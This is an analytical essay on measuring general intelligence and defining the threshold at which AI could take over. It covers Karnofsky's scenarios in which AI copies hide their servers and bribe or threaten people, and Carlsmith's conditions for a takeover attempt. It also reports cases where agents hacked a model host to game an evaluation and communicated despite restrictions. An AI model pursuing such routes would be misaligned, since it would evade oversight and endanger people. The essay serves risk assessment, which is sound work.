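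Suppose there are only three environments. The first rewards an agent for repeating its last action, the second for alternating between two actions, and the third for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later. Agent A is good at forming habits and agent B is good at planning. Describing the three environments takes 1, 2 and 3 bits on machine 1, and 3, 2 and 1 bits on machine 2. Real descriptions would be longer, but short ones keep the arithmetic simple.

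| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Alternate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Plan ahead | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. On machine 2, A scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 and B scores 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.55. B is now ahead, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

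Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any description. In the example, no description changes by more than two bits and no weight by more than a factor of four, but that is enough to reverse the ranking. A translator of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, could change weights by a factor of up to about 10³⁰.

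Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large it can be. They describe an environment in which the first action leads permanently to either "heaven", with maximum reward, or "hell", with no reward. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that chooses heaven then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001.

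An agent's Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on how much weight each environment gets. AIXI scores close to zero if most of the weight goes to environments where the first action it would take leads to zero reward forever. Other weights give an agent that does nothing close to the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

No agent beats another under every choice of weights. To do so, it would have to do at least as well as its rival in every environment, and Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this advantage over another. For any agent, there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish anything else.

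The same theory works much better for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the reference machine adds only a fixed number of errors when the task is to predict a sequence that a computer could generate. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so bad starting assumptions eventually stop mattering. An agent, however, may never try an action that it expects to lead to permanent disaster, and then it never learns that it was wrong.

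The weights in these proofs are deliberately strange, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. Weights from a sensible machine would presumably rank a good learning program above a random one, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are sensible. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve this, because we would still have to choose the standard machine. The problem is worst for comparisons between advanced AI systems, which matter most here. These systems have jagged profiles, so which of two ranks higher can depend on the weights, as it did for A and B.

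### From a definition to a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly. Finding an environment's complexity means ruling out every shorter program that might describe it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, and a test can include only a finite number of them.

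Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by a measure of complexity that can be calculated. One such measure, by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, counts a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that takes a very long time to run no longer counts as simple. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on turning the definition into a practical test.

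Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a different test for people, animals and machines of any speed. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It uses a computable measure of complexity and has three requirements for environments:

- They must distinguish between better and worse agents. An environment that gives every agent the same reward provides no information, however complex it is.
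- They must react immediately, so that the test does not spend most of its time waiting for an action to have consequences.
- They must be balanced in the scores an agent can expect, so that the examiner can sensibly combine results from different environments.

The test also matches its environments to the agent's level. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did, which should help to separate highly capable systems. The test has a clear advantage above human level because the environment calculates the rewards without the examiner needing to know the best strategy, and a program can keep generating more complex environments after people can no longer solve them. But the examiner still has to choose which kinds of environment to generate, so a milder form of the reference machine problem remains.

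In the thesis *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave a prototype universal intelligence test to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns which actions earn rewards. The aim was to see whether the difference in scores matched the real difference in intelligence. Insa Cabrera proposed changes to the prototypes and left a truly universal test for future work. This check works because we already know that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. For two systems well above human level, there might be no accepted answer to check the scores against.

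### AGI, ASI and AIXI on one scale

In Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the Legg–Hutter score to argue that AGI, ASI and AIXI lie on one continuum of intelligence, with AIXI at the end. They don't give a score for AGI or ASI, and say they need only a significant difference between the two. Part of their case is that known algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to get closer to it with more computation. This suggests that intelligence can keep rising past human level without a fundamental barrier. The simplest of these algorithms are impractical, because steady gains would require computation to grow very rapidly.

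Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal". Nobody can compute it, and the set of all computable tasks may be too broad for a useful comparison with people. They consider limiting the set to tasks that people care about now or will in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. The score also applies to a system that learns over its whole lifetime, unlike a language model that has finished training, so a fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data. They base their working definitions on human standards instead.

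The continuum is not itself evidence of gradual progress, because any single-number score puts all systems on one line. Leike and Hutter show that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to any score that any agent achieves. But under their heaven-or-hell weights no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, so the scale can have almost nothing in the middle. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect the abilities of real systems to be jagged even if the ideal score rises smoothly with computation. That score could therefore rise smoothly while the particular abilities that a takeover requires jump suddenly.

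## Defining takeover capability by what could still stop it

Whether a takeover would succeed depends on a few particular abilities and the defences against them, so even a perfect measure of general intelligence would be only an indirect guide. Another approach is to define the danger level by what people could still do to prevent a takeover. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls an AI takeover-capable when plausible interventions on human institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover.

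Suppose a company discovers copies of its AI running on its servers without permission. If outsiders could still defeat the takeover attempt by forcing the company to improve its security, the AI is not takeover-capable. It is takeover-capable if the copies could hold out against anything governments might realistically do in the next few months. A public warning is useful before an AI reaches this threshold, because someone can still act on it, but may come too late afterward.

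An AI meets the definition if it could take over by itself, or if a group of people could use it to seize power almost at once and then resist any attempt to remove them. An AI that always obeys its owners could therefore be takeover-capable.

### Objections that shaped the definition

Greenblatt arrived at this wording in an online exchange about an earlier definition. Under that definition, an AI was capable of takeover if an attempt would have more than a 25% chance of success in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. Indirect routes counted, such as escaping and building a stronger AI, helping the AI's developers grab power, or working with a rival of the United States.

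Another participant objected that existing AI might already qualify. If only one company or country could ever have powerful AI, it would eventually gain a huge advantage over everyone else, however weak its current models were. The danger would come mostly from the lack of rivals and very little from the model. The participant suggested that the 25% condition require the AIs themselves to hold the power at the end. Greenblatt's revised definition includes this requirement for takeovers by an AI, adds the test of human intervention, and keeps takeovers by people as a separate route.

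The participant then asked what could stop China from taking over if no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its data centres underground, so permanently preventing a takeover would be extremely difficult, but delaying one would be much easier. Greenblatt replied that delay should count as prevention. This makes the definition easier to apply, but it leaves open how long the delay must be, since a ten-year delay would clearly be worth something and a one-week delay might not be.

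The participant also proposed replacing the threshold with two comparisons. The first is between the risk of an AI-assisted takeover if AI developers get excellent security today and the risk if someone steals their current models just before that. If the theft would at least double the risk, the current models are dangerous to lose. The second is between the risk if developers become good today at recognising which models are too dangerous to deploy and the risk if that happens six months from now. If the delay would double the risk, the models they might deploy in the meantime are dangerous.

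These comparisons isolate the danger of current models because security and judgement end up equally good in both versions. Greenblatt thought the comparisons were even harder to reason about than the original definition. Doubling is also an odd standard, since a rise in risk from 3% to 6% would meet it but a larger rise, from 20% to 30%, would not.

### How the threshold can move while the model stays the same

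Whether an AI meets a definition based on what could stop it depends on its circumstances as well as its abilities. A single copy of a model on an isolated computer may be harmless, but ten million copies with internet access and administrator rights in thousands of companies would be much harder to stop. Support from a government or a large company would add to the difficulty.

Defences also change. As with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a model that could take over this year might fail next year, for instance because engineers have repaired the software flaws it relied on. Other changes can lower the threshold. A fully automated factory for armed drones would let an AI that is good at planning acquire an army without inventing anything. Slow institutions also lower the threshold, because the definition allows only a few months for intervention.

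Some definitions of advanced AI already include some of these circumstances. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" as a system that has every interface available to a person working remotely, including internet access, and can carry out tasks that take weeks. An equally intelligent system that only answered questions would not meet this description.

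### The case for a threshold near human level

Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs would not need superintelligence to defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, and Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

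The estimate comes from dividing the computation used in training by the computation one copy uses in a year. Suppose training requires 10³⁰ operations and each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. One copy then uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the training computation would run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, there would be only 3 million. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs, which rises if the AI needs long reasoning to reach human level.

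Karnofsky expects the initial population of AI copies to grow, since they could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. He also supposes that each copy might be as skilled as a highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader, so his "human-level" AI is closer to an expert than to a typical person.

In January 2026 Amodei made a similar argument about fewer but more capable AIs. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners and wrote that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

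Karnofsky argues that a hostile population of AIs would first find somewhere safe to run, so that people could not stop it by switching off its servers. The AIs might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. They would not need bodies, since they could recruit human allies and operate robots and weapons remotely. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too, and people can still start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

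His argument assumes that the AIs coordinate against humans. Without that assumption, their numbers matter much less, because many of the copies would be helping to defend people. Recent incidents make at least limited coordination more believable. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that agents also chose leaders and put pressure on one another. Keeping a plan against humanity secret for months would still be much harder than cheating on a test together.

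The forum post *How dangerous is human-level AI?* asks why no individual has taken over the world, and whether the same obstacles would stop an AI with similar abilities.

| What stops a person | Would it stop a human-level AI? |
|---|---|
| Most people do not want to rule the world | Only if the AI's goals also rule it out |
| A person can die at any time | Deleting one AI is easy, but destroying many copies is much harder |
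| People cannot back up or edit their brains | An AI could test changes on copies, though at first it might improve only as fast as human engineers could manage |
| Rivals seize the same opportunities | Probably, since other AIs of similar ability would be competing too |
| People of similar strength agree not to attack each other | Unclear, because an AI that offered such a deal would reveal that it had considered a takeover |

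The post concludes that a human-level AI could be more or less dangerous than an individual person, depending on its circumstances. One commenter adds that human rulers must stop soldiers and officials from stealing, deserting or rebelling. An AI with an army of loyal copies would not have this problem, and neither would a person who owned such an army.

Another commenter suggests that a would-be world ruler might face a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of ending the attempt. The chance of getting past all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If a thousand AIs tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 4%. If each obstacle had only a 0.5% chance of stopping an attempt, that chance would be above 99%. A small improvement in reliability could therefore make a group of AIs capable of takeover, even though each AI seemed only slightly better. The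 calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because people would strengthen their defences after the first few failures.

An AI with uneven abilities might try to coerce people once it could carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, even if it was poor at other work. But defenders can benefit from knowing its weaknesses. Go programs that beat the world's best players later lost to much weaker players who had learned about a specific flaw.

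In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala questions whether takeover is the right outcome to watch for. Sotala places a *major* strategic advantage below Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A major advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which could mean ten million or more deaths. An AI might reach this level with one dangerous ability, such as designing biological weapons, without Bostrom's full set of strategic skills.

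In September, Amodei claimed that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Such an AI would probably have a major strategic advantage, but by Greenblatt's definition it would be takeover-capable only if people could not regain control by disconnecting networks, shutting down data centres or taking similar steps.

### The case for a much higher threshold

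People who place the threshold far above human level doubt that more thinking would quickly give AIs more power. Research often depends on experiments, and adding researchers makes little difference if most of the delay comes from equipment. A hundred million digital biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow and for space in a limited number of laboratories, and AIs doing AI research would have to share computers.

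Producing a new weapon also requires someone to obtain materials, build a factory, test the design and make enough weapons to matter, and each step gives the authorities a chance to notice. Karnofsky replies that AIs could avoid much of this work by taking control of existing weapons, or by helping to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Biological weapons might also need less industry than conventional ones. These replies are more convincing in a world with many robots and automated weapons than in one where people still operate most equipment.

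Mass manipulation might also fail as a route to takeover, because persuading someone to change an opinion is much easier than persuading them to commit treason, and a plan becomes harder to keep secret with every new recruit. Karnofsky's scenarios rely less on changing the minds of whole populations and more on influencing a few powerful people, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, whom the AIs could threaten or bribe as well as persuade.

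A human-level AI that killed everyone would also have to survive afterwards, which would mean keeping power stations running and replacing broken hard drives. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* suggests that many specialised copies might manage this, but probably couldn't prepare for it without anyone noticing. This obstacle applies mainly to extinction, because an AI that ruled over people could make them do the maintenance.

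Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They recommend identifying each way an agent could cause serious harm and building defences against it. They regard cyberattacks as urgent because agents can carry them out without human help, but they also want defences against biological and military risks. They point out that agents in the 2026 incidents showed their bad behaviour while they were still poor at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

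They also admit that, in their earlier work, they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. Both mistakes count against the view that the threshold is high, because good defences raise it only if people put them in place before the AI needs to be stopped.

Unreliability is another reason to think current systems are well below the threshold. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between AI agents' capability and their reliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now. A takeover plan with a thousand steps would fail unless the agents made extremely few serious errors. Skorburg does not expect the gap to last, because companies want reliable agents for ordinary work.

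The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects AI to pass through the disputed range too quickly for it to matter much where that range lies. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts that human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence. It cites Go, where AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to the best in about a year. A commenter replies that several years of human-level AI would change the world that superintelligence arrived in. People could use AI in those years to strengthen their defences, but they might also give it control of more weapons and more of the economy.

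The disagreement is therefore partly about the environment the AI would act in. Karnofsky imagines AIs that work together and have spread through the economy, while Kapoor and Narayanan hope for more tightly controlled agents and societies with stronger defences. Both views could be right about the same model under different conditions.

### What an AI needs besides ability

An AI that could take over might never try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has listed what would have to be true before an AI rationally chose to attempt it. Four of his prerequisites concern the way it makes and follows plans:

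- **Agentic planning capability:** it can make and evaluate plans for reaching a goal.
- **Planning-driven behaviour:** its plans actually determine what it does.
- **Execution coherence:** it keeps to a plan for long enough to finish it. People who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail this condition.
- **Takeover-inclusive search:** it considers takeover among its options and understands the possible benefits.

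Two more conditions concern the AI's goals. It must care about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period for a takeover to be useful. An AI that wants only to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

Finally, its incentives must favour the attempt. Carlsmith considers its chance of success, how much it values success, how it views the actions required, how bad failure would be, and how attractive its best peaceful alternative is. These can be put into a simplified formula. Let *p* be the chance of success, *S* the value the AI places on success after subtracting anything it dislikes about the methods, *F* the value of failure and *B* the value of the best peaceful option. An AI that maximises expected value attempts a takeover when

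$$pS + (1-p)F > B, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B-F}{S-F}$$

assuming it prefers success to failure. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and the peaceful option 60, the AI needs more than a 60% chance of success. If failure is worth −100, it needs more than 80%. The same system would thus behave peacefully at a 70% chance in the second case and attack in the first.

Carlsmith uses this kind of reasoning to criticise the classic argument for AI risk, which often assumes that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. When *p* is almost 1, how bad failure would be for the AI hardly matters. An AI with many ways to take over can also find one that avoids whatever it was trained not to do. At intermediate levels, success is uncertain and there may be only a few ways to take over, such as hacking data centres or deceiving employees. Training an AI to avoid those particular actions might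 then be enough to prevent a takeover, even if the training is imperfect.

Most items on Carlsmith's list do not follow from high ability alone. A chess program can be far better than any person without making any plans outside the game, while an ordinary office assistant may need most of the planning skills on the list. People could also supply whatever an AI lacks. In a coup, human leaders could provide the goal and the long-term plan, so the AI would not need ambitions of its own.

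Carlsmith also assumes that the AI estimates its chances fairly well. An overconfident AI might attempt a takeover long before it could succeed. A failed attempt could give people a valuable warning, but it could also kill many of them.

### How evaluators judge the risk in practice

Companies and outside reviewers have to judge the risk from indirect evidence. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner, Karnofsky and colleagues, judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

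Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them cause harm undetected. Later claims are that hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists weaknesses in this argument: the models might be better at covert action than its tests show, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise evaluations more often than researchers realise.

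METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

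The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but METR states that nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed. The reviewers assessed the chance of catastrophic harm, which includes events much smaller than a takeover, so their conclusion does not show how far below the takeover threshold the models are.

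This reassurance could disappear as the models improve, because the low rating depends mainly on their limited ability. Each substantial gain in ability weakens the case, whereas a rating based mainly on safeguards might still hold for a more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research.

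METR has tried to apply a similar assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies operate outside the company's control. Even so, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to seize control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, which is about as long as Greenblatt's definition gives people to intervene.

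## Levels counted in units of human variation

Greenblatt's takeover threshold depends on an AI's circumstances as well as its abilities, so people can agree on the definition and still not know how far above human ability the threshold lies. Another group of scales describes only the AI and measures its ability in units of the differences between people. For example, people can see that the best programmer in a company is well ahead of the typical one without having a theory of intelligence. An AI might be ahead of the best programmer by half that gap, or by twice that gap.

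### Percentile levels

The simplest method is to rank an AI among people. The best-known scale that does this is the Levels of AGI, introduced in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The scale has a level 0 for software without AI and five levels above that.

| Level | Performance | Examples at a single task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
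| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers, image generators |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of people | AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, Stockfish at chess |

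The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing is people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes level 2 more demanding than it sounds, because a Competent AGI would match a typical chemist at chemistry and a typical translator at translation, which no typical adult can do.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT Emerging overall, although it was Competent at short essays and simple coding. By the same standard, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still rates the AI systems of about 2024 as Emerging.

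Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks to include or what share of them counts as "most". They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not good at everything. They do not propose a test. Google DeepMind was still working on one in March 2026, when Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) published a framework for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public hackathon to build the evaluations for this framework.

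Percentiles stop at 100%, just where the intermediate range begins, and this is a larger problem for measuring that range. The chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero are both at level 5, and so is any later program that beats them both in every game. A general system slightly better than the best person at each task would count as ASI. So would the much stronger ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, which outperforms tens of thousands of experts working together. Morris and colleagues expect concerns about extreme risks to arise mostly at levels 4 and 5, but level 5 has no upper limit and no subdivisions.

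Percentiles also squeeze the top of the human range into very little space. The 99th percentile and the 99.99th are less than one point apart, but the first is one person in 100 and the second is one in 10,000. Romero and colleagues spread these people out by using a logarithm. If a share $p$ of the world's population can do a task, its level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where $B$ is the number of times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a hundred can do a level 2 task. The best of eight billion people would be at about level 9.9, so this scale also runs out of people, only later.

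Romero and colleagues took existing difficulty ratings that assumed a base of 10 for every ability and checked that assumption against results from human tests. They found that equal steps on the ratings are very unequal for people. The base was about 32 for Volume, which is roughly how much material a task involves, and about 5 for Knowledge. At level 5, therefore, only one person in 34 million could do a Volume task, while one in about 3,500 could do a Knowledge task. For Comprehension the base was about 1, meaning that people found tasks with higher ratings hardly any more difficult.

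There is also little human data at the highest levels of ability. Romero and colleagues used school and reasoning tests, then asked language models to estimate how the whole world would have done. When they checked this method on groups with known results, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests and 12 to 16 points on an international school test. An error of that size is tolerable for a task that half of people can do, but for a task that one person in 10,000 can do, it is over a hundred times larger than the success rate.

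### A name for the range above people

*Four Phases of AGI*, a 2024 essay, includes a level that the percentile scale lacks. Its phases are below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent AGI. The third phase begins when people regularly see AI do things that no human they know could have done. The fourth begins when AGI would win a struggle against humanity. Humanity would defeat a below-human AGI and probably a human-level one, and a struggle with a moderately superhuman AGI could go either way.

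"Superintelligent" in this essay therefore means something close to takeover-capable, and better defences would move the boundary as they would Greenblatt's threshold. The lower boundary is harder to use, because it depends on how easily people are impressed and how many experts they know.

The essay treats the phases as blurry bands of different widths, like those of the electromagnetic spectrum, where visible light takes up only a small part. It suggests that the moderately superhuman band could be wide. Large companies and governments employ between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of people, so several factors of ten may separate an AI that can outcompete one person from an AI that can outcompete society. This estimate, like Hall's levels, uses a number of people as a measure of ability. The band could also be wide because shortages of data, hardware or electricity slow progress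 within it. The essay lists measuring general intelligence beyond the human range as an unsolved problem.

### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers a way to measure that range in multiples of the gap between the median person and the best person in a field, counting up from the best person. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best researcher at an AI company is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. An ASI has the same kind of lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

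Counting levels in units of human variation needs only an interval scale, because it uses ratios of differences. The ratio of two temperature differences, for example, is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, even though the scales have different zeros. Chalmers's AI++ also compares two gaps, but one of them is the gap between people and mice. When the unit is a gap between people, researchers can give the same tasks to the people at both ends of it.

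The first version of the definition is ambiguous. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, describe the AI's lead over the top researcher as "2 doublings more" than that researcher's own lead over the median one, but then explain this as a difference that is "2x greater in log space". Suppose the top researcher's work is worth that of 8 median researchers, a lead of three doublings.

| Wording | AI's lead over the top researcher | Value in top researchers | Value in median researchers |
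|---|---|---|---|
| "2 doublings more" | 3 + 2 = 5 doublings | 32 | 256 |
| "2x greater in log space" | 3 × 2 = 6 doublings | 64 | 512 |

The two versions agree only if the top researcher is worth exactly 4 median ones. If the top researcher were worth 64, the versions would differ by a factor of 16. The second wording fits the short definition better because it doubles the gap. The same forecast includes two earlier milestones, a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, which matter mainly for how fast AI research would go.

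In December, AI Futures (2025) replaced the doublings with standard deviations. The new method has three steps:

1. Imagine an unlimited supply of people like those in the comparison group, for instance from parallel Earths.
2. Find the percentage of these people that the AI outperforms.
3. Convert that percentage into standard deviations above the median, using a normal curve. An AI that outperforms 99.9% of them is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median.

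If $s$ is the result for each person or system, a superintelligent AI researcher has to satisfy

$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

The median is zero on this scale, so the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best person. If each standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's work by the same amount, this matches the "log space" wording, and the AI in the example is again worth 512 median researchers.

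The milestone for a superintelligent AI researcher depends on the size of the comparison group. In a company with 1,000 researchers, the best is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which puts the milestone at 9.3. In a company with 100, the best is at about 2.3 and the milestone is at 7.0. The smaller company could therefore announce a superintelligent AI researcher with a considerably weaker system.

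AI Futures avoids this problem for ASI by fixing the comparison group. Its "median professional" is the median performer among everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if they had all trained professionally for the task. Nobody has trained such a group, so its median and its best member are estimates. The definition also gives the AI three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, and requires it to reach this standard in 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

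AI Futures has another, lower general milestone called top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would therefore be roughly at zero on the scale that measures the distance up to ASI. There are no named general levels between the two, but they would be easy to add using this scale, for example at one gap above the best humans.

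### Standard deviations per tenfold gain

The ruler is more useful if we can estimate how much AI progress it takes to move along it. Greenblatt offers two models of this in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Both models start when AI has fully automated AI research and is about as good as the best human researchers, then estimate the effect of each tenfold gain in effective compute from better algorithms. Greenblatt's median guess is about six such gains in the first year.

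In both models, a tenfold gain lets a company run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. The models differ in how they describe the improvement in each copy's ability.

In the rank-order model, each gain improves an AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20, so the 1,000th best software engineer becomes the 50th best. If an AI is already the best, a further tenfold improvement in rank makes it as good as the best engineer from ten imaginary Earths. Six gains improve the rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million.

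The standard-deviation model adds about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold gain. Greenblatt shows what these are worth in a profession with two million members:

| Standard deviations above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | about 300,000th |
| 2 | about 50,000th |
| 3 | about 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | slightly better than the best |
| 6 | best from 500 Earths |
| 7 | best from 400,000 Earths |

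Each additional standard deviation above the median increases a person's rarity by a larger factor than the one before. Going from 2 to 3 makes a person about 17 times rarer, and going from 5 to 6 about 290 times rarer. The two models therefore give similar results for a person 1.5 standard deviations above the median, where gaining another 1.2 improves rank by a factor of about 19. Their results differ much more at the top of the human range. For an AI at 5 standard deviations, the same gain improves rank by a factor of about 1,000, while the rank-order model still gives 20.

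Greenblatt prefers the standard-deviation model overall, but expects rank order to be more accurate near the level of top humans, where AI has historically progressed more slowly than the standard-deviation model implies. Further above that level, the progress implied by rank order seems too slow. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program we could build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a player who could beat it.

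The figure of 1.2 comes from several rough comparisons. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam, and three other results fell between these. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which suggests a gain of about 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about 1 standard deviation at each step on programming and mathematics contests. Each step probably used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

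Two other comparisons give higher numbers. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6, but people with larger brains may have other advantages, such as fewer harmful mutations. Redwood Research describes the result as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

The estimate is for progress from better algorithms after AI has automated AI research. Buying ten times as many chips might divide the benefits differently between ability, speed and number of copies, and Greenblatt would give a lower figure for progress at current levels of ability.

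### How far away ASI would be

We can combine the two approaches to estimate the distance from the best humans to ASI. The best of 10,000 people is about 3.7 standard deviations above the median. An ASI would be above that person by twice that gap, or 7.4 standard deviations, which puts it about 11.2 above the median. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain in effective compute, an AI that had just matched the best person would need about six more tenfold gains (7.4 / 1.2) to become an ASI.

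This is only an illustration. It takes the definition from one group and the rate of progress from another, and the figure of 10,000 people is arbitrary. Other comparison groups give quite different answers:

| Size of group | Best person above the median | ASI above the best person | Tenfold gains needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
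| 10 million | 5.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 |

The rate of progress matters even more. For the group of 10,000, the brain-size estimates would reduce the six gains to between one and four.

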